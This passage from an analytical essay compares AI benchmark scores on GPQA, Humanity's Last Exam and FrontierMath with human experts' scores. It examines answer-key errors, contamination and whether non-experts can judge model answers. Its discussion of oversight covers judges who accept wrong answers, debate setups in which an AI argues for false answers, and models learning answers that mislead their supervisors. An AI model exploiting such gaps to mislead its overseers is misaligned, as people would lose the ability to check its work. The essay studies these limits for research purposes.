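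Zhang and colleagues later gave this test to their ten novices. With only the web, the novices scored 5.1%, compared with 22.2% for the experts. The novices' answers had played no part in choosing the questions, so their score is free of the selection effect found in GPQA's Diamond subset. The experts' score is more than four times the novices', which is close to the ratio on GPQA after correcting for guessing. But the two groups of non-experts were quite different. GPQA's were mostly trained scientists, and a scientist from another field would probably do better at virology than someone without scientific training.

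The table lists what each team measured. Where the last column reads "assumed", the test may still be far too hard for outsiders, but there is no human score from which to calculate by how much.

| Test | Who was tested | Conditions | Outsiders' failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Experts in each question's field, and skilled non-experts from other fields | Non-experts had the web but no AI and spent over 35 minutes per question on average | Measured during construction |
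| Humanity's Last Exam | Nobody, for a human score, during construction; later, ten novices on some biology-related questions | Novices had the web, with or without AI | Assumed during construction; later measured on a small scale by Zhang and colleagues |
| FrontierMath | About forty mathematicians and strong undergraduates, in eight teams | 23 problems in 4.5 hours, with the web and code but no AI | Assumed |
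| Virology Capabilities Test | Non-experts during construction; virologists on matched questions; later, ten novices | Virologists had 15–30 minutes per question and the internet, but no AI or colleagues; the novices' 5.1% is for the web without AI | Measured during construction, and again by Zhang and colleagues |

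## Comparing model scores with human scores

Premise 2 holds if models with higher scores are right more often than the people they are compared with. The margin is wide on GPQA, where the best model answers about 96% of the Diamond questions correctly, while OpenAI's PhD holders answered about 70% correctly. On FrontierMath, the only measured human score comes from one competition at MIT. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has no measured expert score to compare models with.

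### GPQA Diamond

Most scores in this table come from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard on which one evaluator tested 138 models. The GPT-4 score is from Bowman's 2023 talk, and the GPT-6 Astra score is an independent result from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Dates are approximate release dates.

| Date | Model | Score | Human figure passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | GPT-4 with web search | 39% | Non-experts, 34% (wider set) |
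| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 50.3% | |
| Late 2024 | o1 | 73.2% | GPQA's experts, 65% (wider set); PhD holders, 69.7% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 84.1% | GPQA's experts, 81.2% (Diamond) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | |

Models scored higher than the non-experts almost from the start, though only by five points. OpenAI's announcement of o1 made the date when models passed the PhD holders look more certain than it is. OpenAI measured 77.3% for o1, but Vals AI measured 73.2%, which is only 3.5 points above the PhD holders' score, and the statistical error on 198 questions is about 3 points. The lead was clear a few months later with o3.

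To check whether developers inflate the scores they publish, Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond itself on one leading model from each of eight developers. Seven of the developers had published a score, and six of those scores were higher than Epoch AI's. The largest difference among the six was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Independent scores are sometimes higher than the developer's. Google reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*, about a point less than Vals AI measured.

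By September 2026, GPQA could no longer separate the best models. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its main index, and Vals AI stopped running it on new models. Anthropic had already announced that it would stop reporting GPQA scores, according to R&D World. The strongest public models of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, after these decisions. Mowshowitz's (2026) list of the benchmarks OpenAI graphed for the GPT-6.2 launch, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, does not include GPQA, FrontierMath or HLE.

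### FrontierMath before and after its correction

Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, so scores from before and after that date come from different versions of the test. Scores on Tier 4, the hardest set, also have to be kept separate from scores on Tiers 1–3.

| Date | Model | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 | Original | 25% (OpenAI) |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | Original | 32% (OpenAI), 11% (Epoch AI) |
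| Spring 2025 | o4-mini-medium | Original | 19% (Epoch AI) |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Original Tier 4 | 39.6% (developer's figure) |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected Tier 4 | 87.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected Tier 4 | 97.6% |

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 essay by a former mathematical olympiad medallist, gives the o3 and o3-mini scores, and a review by the website CodingFleet gives the GPT-5.5 Pro score. OpenAI lists the scores on the corrected Tier 4. That tier has 43 problems, 41 of them private, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

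The jump from 39.6% to 87.8% in about two months is partly due to Epoch AI correcting 12 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems and removing 7. A flawless model that lost credit on all 19 would have scored 62% on the original set.

Testing conditions affect scores much more here than on GPQA. OpenAI's score for o3-mini is almost three times Epoch AI's. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, explained that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than users of the public version could.

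Only o4-mini-medium has been compared directly with people, at the MIT competition, where it roughly matched the average team. Nobody has published a human score for Tier 4. The MIT teams together solved only 35% of a set that contained no Tier 4 problems, so a similar team given an afternoon would almost certainly do far worse on Tier 4 than GPT-6 Astra. Specialists with several days per problem might do much better.

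By October 2025, AI models had collectively solved 57% of the original problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. That is above the 52% estimated for the pooled MIT teams, but the comparison proves little because the models' figure counts successes across many models and repeated runs, while the human estimate is based on eight teams that each had one afternoon.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

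Tools such as web search and code execution raise scores on HLE, so the table lists those results separately.

| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | The four main models used as filters | 2.7–8.0% | |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | | 26.6% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |
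| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4% | |

Fortune (2025) reported the deep research score, and R&D World (2026) reported the June scores. Vellum, a software company, reported Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis measured the Opus 5.5 score itself. Its score for Fable 5.1 was 59.1%, nearly two points lower than Anthropic's, so the last two rows are not a reliable ranking.

Tools help stronger models less. They added 10.8 points for GPT-5.5, which scored 41.4% without them, but only 4.1 points for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools, well behind Fable 5.1, even though it led by almost ten points on FrontierMath's Tier 4. So a model that beats another in mathematics can still be weaker across a wide range of subjects.

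Some of these scores combine answers from more than one model. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block certain questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions in Artificial Analysis' test. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those questions instead, and together the two models scored 53%, then the highest Artificial Analysis had recorded. Anyone who used Fable 5 with this fallback switched on would also have received answers from both models.

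In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on it and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Scores on the new set are not directly comparable with earlier HLE scores because the questions are different.

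With AI help, novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 27.8% on HLE's biology-related questions. Models now score far higher, but nobody has measured how well a specialist does on them.

### Time, money and search

People and models worked under very different conditions, and on GPQA most of the differences favoured the people. The non-experts had over half an hour per question and could search the web. In Vals AI's runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 66 seconds per question on average. The prompt contained only the question, the options and an instruction to reason step by step, with no mention of a search tool.

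The model was also much cheaper. It used about 7,700 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, which cost at most nine cents at Google's prices. At the rate GPQA paid its experts, nine cents would have paid for roughly three seconds of their time.

People might still have done better with more time. But to match GPT-6 Astra, the PhD holders would have had to gain more than 26 points by correctly answering nearly nine out of ten of the questions they missed. The statistical error on a model's score of 96% is about 1.4 points, and the gap between developers' and independent scores is usually under 3, so neither explains much of the margin. Guessing also narrows the margin. After the same correction for guessing as before, the model's score is about 95% and the PhD holders' score is about 60%.

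The budget is a more serious problem on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* allows a model up to a million tokens per problem, the length of several long books, and lets it run Python code. The MIT teams could also run code, but they had far less time per problem than Epoch AI thinks a specialist needs. The scores therefore support premise 2 for people under tight time limits, but they are much weaker evidence about a mathematician who has a week.

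OpenAI's launch table also gives each model's best result across effort settings, which control how long the model is allowed to reason. Picking the best of several results raises a score slightly. In Artificial Analysis' GPQA runs, GPT-6 Astra's two highest settings differed by 0.2 points.

### Questions that models may have seen in training

GPQA's questions have been public since 2023 and HLE's since early 2025, so a model's training data could include the questions and their answers. Developers can also tune their models to a popular test without copying any of its questions. The University of Sydney (2026) compares this to cramming for an exam and notes that HLE scores rose after the questions went online.

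Unlike the differences in time or reporting, memorisation could in principle explain the whole margin over PhD holders. Suppose a model knew a share *m* of the Diamond answers by heart and was only as good as the PhD holders on the rest. Its score would be

*m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.697.

For that to equal 96.3%, *m* must be about 0.88, or about 174 of the 198 questions. A developer could train a model to do this on purpose, but it is harder to believe that it happened by accident at every company whose models score above 90%.

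Vals AI's results give some evidence against memorisation. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o came out a year after GPQA's questions but scored only 53.8%, so having the questions online was not enough to produce a high score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.6% without extended reasoning and 85.9% with it. A memorised answer should not need the extra reasoning, although reasoning might help a model recall something it has half learned. One version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored five points lower with reasoning, so this evidence is not very strong.

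Tests with unpublished questions are a better check for contamination. FrontierMath's problems are almost all private, and scores on it have risen at least as sharply as on GPQA. This shows that models can become very good at hard technical questions without finding the answers online, though it doesn't prove that GPQA scores are free of contamination.

Search tools create a separate risk, because a model can come across the questions online during the test, as some of Zhang and colleagues' novices did. Scores without tools are therefore safer, even though most people who use a model will let it search.

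### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath has a different weakness, which is that OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Even if OpenAI never trained on them, it could use them to choose between versions of a model or to decide which training methods to keep. A contributor of FrontierMath problems, commenting on the 2025 essay, thought OpenAI was probably using the benchmark to improve its models, at least indirectly. Epoch AI was reportedly keeping some problems from OpenAI, but the commenter could find no published results for them.

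The best evidence that high scores do not come mainly from OpenAI's access is that its competitors also score well. Anthropic does not have that access, yet its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the corrected Tier 4, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0%. If access were the main reason for high scores, Sol should have scored higher than Fable 5.1. Access may explain some of GPT-6 Astra's ten-point lead over Fable 5.1, which amounts to four problems, but it cannot explain the 36 problems that Fable 5.1 solved.

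### Right answers without a full argument

All three tests grade only the final answer. On FrontierMath, a mathematician who guessed the answer from a few small cases would get the same credit as one who proved it.

The 2025 essay argues that this made FrontierMath scores misleading. Its author had helped select problems for competitions with numerical answers and had found it surprisingly hard to make such problems creative. When o3-mini scored 32%, the author tried it on Hungarian school competitions that require proofs, and judged it worse than the author had been in ninth grade. One problem was to determine whether a grasshopper could visit every positive integer exactly once while making a jump of every positive length exactly once. The model got it wrong every time, although five Hungarian pupils aged about 14 or 15 had solved it that month.

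Problems also differ in how easy their answers are to guess. The FrontierMath contributor considered resistance to guessing essential, but noted that another contributor, the mathematician Daniel Litt, had not fully taken this requirement into account.

The essay is out of date as a description of current models. OpenAI published proofs of two new results about prime numbers along with GPT-6 Astra. The model helped to show that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Epoch AI has also launched a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which a model must prove or disprove in the proof-checking language Lean, so it can't solve them by lucky guesses.

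The objection still applies to individual answers. A score of 97.6% means that 40 final answers matched the key, but it does not show how many of the 40 arguments were sound. This matters little for premise 2, which is about being right, but it matters more to a supervisor who can judge an answer only by its argument. Scale AI similarly says that a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself show that a model can do research.

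### One model against a set of specialists

Fortune took deep research's 26.6% on HLE as a sign that AI might already be more than a quarter of the way to the limits of human knowledge. This treats 100% as the human score. A large enough group of the right specialists might come close to that, but no single person would. Whether a model has overtaken "humans" therefore depends on whether it is compared with such a group or with one person.

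On a test with equal numbers of chemistry, physics and biology questions, three specialists, one per field, might each get 90% right in their own field and 30% in the other two, while a model gets 80% in all three.

| | Chemistry | Physics | Biology | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 90% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Physicist | 30% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Biologist | 30% | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| Model | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
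| Each question sent to its specialist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The model beats every individual by 30 points overall but scores lower than the relevant specialist on every subject. A company supervising the model can send its chemistry answers to the chemist, so the 50% is irrelevant to how well the company can check them.

The pooled human score would be higher still. If the three make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them miss a question is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 5%, which gives a pooled score of about 95%. But this overstates what the group could do in practice, because on some chemistry questions only the physicist would have the right answer, and the others would have no good reason to believe the physicist over the chemist.

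This objection is weaker for GPQA and the Virology Capabilities Test, where the experts answered questions in their own fields. On both tests, models beat experts whom a sensible supervisor might have consulted.

The scores show that models are right more often than a typical PhD holder in the field, but not that they beat the person who knows most about each question. One of ChemExplain's chemists scored 94.1% within a single specialty, which is close to what the best models score on GPQA.

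At GPQA's rates, paying experts to spend 15 minutes on each of a million model answers would cost about $25 million, not counting the work of matching each answer to the right expert. A developer could afford this for a sample of answers, or for the few that matter most.

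## What an answer key written by experts can and cannot show

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, which means that on about 191 of the 198 questions it chose the option the question's writer had marked as correct. At least one person therefore knew each of those answers before any model tried the question, and could have labelled it for training. No score on this benchmark, however high, can show that a model has gone beyond what any human can grade.

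A model also gets no credit for being right where the expert who wrote the answer key was wrong. Suppose the key to a 100-question test contains five mistakes. A model that answered every question correctly would score 95, while the experts who wrote the key would together score 100, because they would be graded against their own answers.

### Writers choose questions they can already answer

This argument is less reassuring for developers than it seems, because a writer starts from something they know and looks for a question, while a labeller is given a question and has to find the answer. For example, anyone with a calculator can multiply two ten-digit primes and ask for the factors of the product, even though they could not have found those factors by hand.

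GPQA's question writers could supply an answer to every question, but experts who tried one another's questions disagreed with the key on about a third.

Each problem in FrontierMath's Tier 4 came from several weeks of research by a mathematics professor or postdoc, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied. Some questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) come from contributors' own experiments, which outside reviewers often cannot check against published work. The contributor may be the only person who can determine the correct answers to those questions.

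HLE's contributors supplied about two and a half questions each on average, and could choose topics they already knew. A developer with 2,500 difficult questions from elsewhere would have to find the right specialist for each one.

The answer-key argument therefore refutes the claim that these scores show models surpassing all people. It does not affect premise 2, which compares models only with the people who were tested.

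### Rein's accuracy ceiling

Mistakes in the key also change what a rising score means. David Rein treats the share of sound questions in a test as a ceiling on accuracy, and estimated it at 74% for GPQA's unfiltered questions. If models learn to answer the sound questions first, a rise towards 74% means they are getting better at science. Above 74%, Rein expects further gains to come increasingly from predicting question writers' mistakes.

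Let *s* be the share of sound questions, *a* the model's accuracy on them, and *m* the share of flawed questions on which the model gives the answer in the key. Then

*score* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *m*.

A model that answered every sound question correctly and guessed among four options on the rest would score 80.5% (0.74 + 0.26 × 0.25). To score higher, it would have to match the writers' mistakes more often than by chance.

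A model or a person can identify the intended answer to a flawed question without having seen the key. GPQA's quantum computing question had faulty wording, which was never fixed, and a wrong coefficient. A physicist who contacted Rein could still pick out the intended option because it satisfied general conditions that any valid answer must meet. Typing errors and common misconceptions can also be predictable.

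Rein thought that the filtering for the Diamond subset had removed most of the mistakes, and estimated that 74% to 100% of the remaining questions were sound, probably near the top of that range. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% is consistent with that estimate. If the model only guesses on flawed questions, it could score that high only if at least 95% of the subset is sound, meaning at most about ten questions are flawed.

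If there are more than ten, the model must be matching some of the mistakes, either by predicting them or by having memorised the published key. Questions whose answer in the key is known to be wrong are a useful test for memorisation, because a model that works out the answer should usually disagree with the key.

A lucky guess is so unlikely on FrontierMath that the ceiling is close to *s*, unless a solver can work out the intended answer despite the flaw. Errors in FrontierMath therefore matter more.

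### How many FrontierMath problems had errors

Estimates of FrontierMath's error rate rose about eightfold in under two years.

| Date | Basis | Share of problems with errors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second review of a random sample by mathematicians | About 5% |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's deliberately cautious assumption | 10% |
| May 2026 | Flags from an AI-assisted review | About a third |
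| June 2026 | Problems corrected or removed | 42% |

At launch, Besiroglu and colleagues compared the first figure to the error rate of ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled images. Digital Applied wrongly applies that comparison to the 42%.

The early review covered only 35 problems and found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Two wrong answers in 35 are compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 19%. If the missing assumptions were in six different problems from the wrong answers, 23% of the sample already had some defect. Part of the later rise may therefore come from counting more kinds of defect. But if the sample was typical of the finished benchmark, about 15 of the 35 problems had errors, and the second reviewers found at most about half of them.

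On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It said it believed most of the flags were valid, and that a thorough human review would come before any corrected scores. A month later, it released the new version, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total.

A third of 350 is about 117, so even if every flag from May was valid, someone found another 30 or so flawed problems afterwards. Epoch AI's announcements do not name the AI, say how many flags people rejected, or separate the AI's discoveries from the human reviewers'. The 42% is therefore the share of problems with errors that Epoch AI accepted, and the AI's rate of false alarms is unknown.

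### What the corrections did to scores

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (12 June 2026) described the errors as "small but critical". The models ranked similarly on the corrected test, but all their scores rose. The errors had mainly caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% before the corrections to 72.5% after them. The two figures come from different sources, and the corrections alone can barely explain the rise. If 48 of the original 50 problems were private, 35% is about 17 problems, while 72.5% of the 41 private problems in the new version is about 30. Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in that tier. Solving all 12 would bring GPT-5.5 to 29, and it still failed more than a quarter of the corrected tier. Different testing conditions probably explain part of the rise.

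The audit also casts doubt on an earlier estimate of what models could not do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) estimated that repeated runs would raise the models' combined score on Tiers 1–3 from 57% to at most 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

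The June 2026 version corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, so only 57% had been sound. Models had solved the same share of problems, but this match is partly a coincidence, because a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a flawed problem. Still, many of the problems that looked too hard for models were probably flawed. Ten problems drawn at random from the unsolved ones would likely have included several of these, and a hundred more attempts at a problem with a wrong answer in the key would have achieved nothing.

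### Why estimates for Humanity's Last Exam differ

There are four published estimates of how often experts reject HLE's answers. HLE's creators published the first three in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, published the last.

| Rate | Questions | When a question counted as disputed |
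|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | Whole public set, from a sample of 200 | Students, writers and organisers discussed objections until they agreed |
| 18% | Biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers examined it, and the writer could reply |
| 25% | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert's objection was enough |
| About 29% | Biology and chemistry, text only | Published research directly contradicted the answer |

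The 18% and 25% figures cover the same questions, so they differ only because of the rule for counting objections. Suppose 18% of questions are flawed, reviewers recognise every flawed question, and each reviewer also wrongly rejects 8.5% of the sound ones. One reviewer per question would then flag 25%. With three independent reviewers, that share would rise to 37% if one objection were enough to flag a question, but fall to 20% if a majority had to agree.

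The creators prefer several reviewers because one person can miss a decisive fact. In some cases a reviewer found a decades-old paper, unknown to the others, that proved the answer right. But letting writers respond could make the estimate too low. A writer with co-authorship and possibly prize money at stake has a reason to defend a doubtful answer, and the students checking it may know less about the subject than the writer does.

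FutureHouse used a different standard, since research can contradict an answer without settling whether it is wrong. The creators reply that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and that answers from a contributor's own experiments may not appear in the literature. These points do not justify every answer. For example, the key gives oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. FutureHouse objected that researchers have made only five atoms of it and expect it to be a solid.

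*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later audit from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, AI models made eight attempts at it, and Alibaba's experts made the final decision. Two expert teams then separately proposed repairs for the flawed questions. The auditors accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain.

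Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the written explanation, which does not affect scores, so the repairs do not show that 46% of the answers were wrong. The models' results give a better estimate. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.04 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 9.95 points on the full set. If the whole rise came from the changed questions, they made up 9.95/38.04 of the set, or about 26%. The same calculation gives almost the same figure for four of the other six models with listed scores, and 24% and 29% for the other two.

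That is well above the creators' 15.4%, but the audit could have missed errors that raised models' scores. Its reviewers paid special attention to questions where models and the key strongly disagreed, so a question was less likely to stand out if a model had made the same mistake as the writer. Missing such errors would make the net effect on scores look larger than it was.

With a 26% error rate, Claude Opus 5.5's score of 61.4% on HLE without tools would also understate its accuracy on the sound questions. That accuracy would be about 83% if the model never matched a flawed answer. But models do match some flawed answers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20% on the changed questions before the repairs. If Opus 5.5 did the same, its accuracy on the sound questions would be about 76%.

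### Finding experts' mistakes as evidence of an oversight gap

A high score shows that a model agrees with experts. An audit provides more direct evidence about oversight because it can show that a model is right where experts were wrong.

Other mathematicians checked each FrontierMath problem for correctness and ambiguity before it entered the benchmark, yet more than four in ten still contained errors. Their job was similar to a labeller's, since they had to decide whether a difficult answer was right. HLE's errors are weaker evidence because its reviewers were expected to spend only a few minutes on each question.

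Still, people could confirm the errors once someone pointed them out. One of HLE's flawed questions is about speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes the next token, and a target model accepts it with probability

min(1, *P*(target) / *P*(draft)),

where each *P* is the probability that the model gives to that token. The question asks how often the target accepts a proposal if the same model plays both roles. The key said less than always, because small numerical differences between chips' calculations can change the probabilities. In theory the two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the target always accepts. A reader can check this in a minute, yet the mistake survived HLE's review.

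Sometimes people find the errors without AI. In the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an outside reader found that one of FrontierMath's public problems made no sense as written, and its author agreed when this was pointed out.

The FrontierMath audit therefore shows a gap in finding errors more clearly than a gap in judging them. When an AI points to a particular step, a person can check that step instead of the whole solution, which is much less work. This simple form of assisted oversight seems to have worked, since Epoch AI published its corrections about a month after announcing the flags.

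An audit in which people make the final decision can count only errors that people can confirm. If an AI had flagged a real flaw that no reviewer could understand, the reviewers would have rejected the flag or left the question unresolved. HLE-Verified's 689 uncertain questions could include such cases, though many are there for more ordinary reasons, such as ambiguous wording or Zhai and colleagues' decision to make repairs only in five fields where experts can reliably reproduce an answer.

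### Problems that nobody has solved

Researchers need questions without a known answer to test whether models can do something no person has done. Such a test is possible when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends tasks of this kind to replace tests like GPQA, which require experts who can do the tasks themselves.

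By the end of July 2026, AI had solved three of the 50 unsolved problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, according to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The answer-key argument does not apply to those three, since nobody could have written down their answers in advance.

Epoch AI uses Lean to check solutions to its benchmark of Erdős problems. A mathematician or an AI writes the statement and its proof in Lean's formal language. A program then checks that every step follows from the rules, so nobody has to understand the proof to know that it is valid.

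Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. If it leaves out a condition, a model could disprove it with a trivial example without resolving the intended problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 50 of the 68 statements came from an existing Google project and that an AI wrote the other 18. Those 18 had passed an initial review, but Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts, so it was looking for experts to check them again. Lean may also contain bugs, though Epoch AI expects them to cause false results very rarely.

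This makes the human's job much smaller. OpenAI's solution to another Erdős problem, about points in the plane exactly one unit apart, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the paper could cite. No person could sensibly read all of it, but a mathematician can read the statement at the top.

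In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how tightly waves can concentrate. A Lean version of the proof existed a day later. Mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture since 1991, so the result shows models surpassing people in a way that no GPQA score could. The people supervising the models could tell that the proof was good even though they could not produce it themselves, so the result does not show an oversight gap.

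Individual successes like this do not show how often a model would succeed. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), warns that "successes are announced and failures are not." Epoch AI's benchmark avoids this problem by reporting every attempt under fixed conditions. With a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Extra attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five and cost over $220,000. The paper adds that OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs solved many of the rest. Low scores on the original test were a poor guide to what models would achieve two months later.

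When a proof has no Lean version, experts still have to read it. In June 2026, mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI proofs for a test called First Proof. They accepted a proof if any flaws were minor and easy to repair. The best model passed on six or seven of the ten problems, depending on a borderline decision. The problems' authors had their own proofs, but the graders did not require the AI proofs to match them. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, a few correct solutions were new and very different from the authors' own. The grading took two days, but according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reviewing a mathematical proof usually takes half a year or more.

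## Whether people who cannot answer a question can judge an answer

Premise 3 is that people who cannot answer a question cannot judge an answer to it. GPQA's non-experts scored 34%, but this does not test the premise directly, because they had to answer the questions themselves. A supervisor starts with the model's answer, usually with some reasoning, and has to decide whether to accept it.

### Accuracy and catching errors

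Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 950 are right. A judge who accepts every answer makes the correct decision 95% of the time but catches no errors. A more careful judge accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 40% of the wrong ones. That makes 855 + 20 = 875 correct decisions, an accuracy of only 87.5%, but the careful judge's rejections help locate errors. An expert who rechecked the 115 rejected answers would find 20 errors, compared with about six in a random sample of the same size.

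A better measure than accuracy is the acceptance margin, which is the share of right answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers they accept. It is 90 − 60 = 30 points for the careful judge and zero for the judge who accepts everything. A judge with a margin of zero is useless for training, because right and wrong answers earn the same score on average. If the margin is positive, right answers score higher on average, but the model may still learn to produce the wrong answers that the judge tends to accept.

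Even a useful judge can be wrong to overrule the model. Of the 115 answers the careful judge rejects, 95 are right. When a model is right 95% of the time, right answers outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so a rejected answer is probably wrong only if the judge rejects wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate of right ones. The careful judge rejects them at four times the rate. As models improve, people therefore find it harder to raise accuracy by overruling them, even if they can still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

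Judges' accuracy in experiments depends on how often the AI was right. If it was usually right, they could score well just by agreeing with it. Some researchers avoid this by making the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time. Someone who always agrees then scores 50%, and a judge with accuracy *a* has an acceptance margin of 2*a* − 1, so an accuracy of 75% means a margin of 50 points.

### When checking is easier than solving

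*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) notes that supervising stronger models with weaker judges assumes that recognising or criticising a right answer is easier than producing one.

People who cannot answer a question are most likely to be able to judge an answer when they can test it directly, as they can test the factors of a large number by multiplying them. But if a model answers GPQA's question about isomers with only a number, the checker has to work through the chemistry.

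If the model shows its reasoning, the checker can look at one step at a time. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and a physicist can check the three that involve arithmetic or a fact that is easy to look up. If every wrong solution contains one wrong step, equally likely to be any of the ten, the physicist catches 30% of the wrong solutions and never rejects a right one. This physicist could not have solved the problem and cannot confirm that any solution is right, but has the same 30-point margin as the careful judge.

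Reasoning helps much less when the mistake is an omission, such as an isomer left out of the solution. Every step may be correct, and noticing the omission can take as much knowledge as solving the problem.

Checking a solution to a problem can even be harder than solving it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that a subtly incorrect program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one from scratch.

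### Questioning an AI assistant

Anthropic's 2022 study, which proposed testing oversight on tasks that only specialists can do, also included a small experiment led by Sam Bowman. Some participants answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. Others had only five minutes to answer each question about a story of around 5,000 words. All the questions had four options, and participants could question an AI assistant however they liked.

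| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90% | 94% |

Participants who used the model scored higher than they did without it, and higher than the model's best scores. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked it about background facts before showing it the question. Others restarted the conversation and asked again to see whether its answer changed, or turned each option into a separate true-or-false question.

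The experiment was very small, with five participants per task. The researchers excluded one participant from each task because that person did much better alone than the model did. This kept the model more knowledgeable than the people supervising it, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor would not, although their accuracy barely improved as they went on.

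Access to the model made people more confident as well as more accurate. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. The researchers also combined the four participants' answers into a vote weighted by confidence. When that vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a simpler possible explanation for the gains on the exam questions. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. They sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and in a second set of data the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the model had helped, longer conversations might have gone with better answers. However, the same correlation would appear if people asked more about harder questions,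 so it does not show which explanation is right.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy could have been enough. After correcting for guessing, a score of 57% means that participants knew about 43% of the answers. If they gave those answers and copied the model on the other 57% of questions, they would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 76%.

Participants actually scored 75%. The calculation assumes that the model did as well on the questions people couldn't answer as on the others, which is somewhat generous. Still, the exam result is compatible with premise 3, because participants could have beaten the model even if they overruled it only when they knew the answer themselves.

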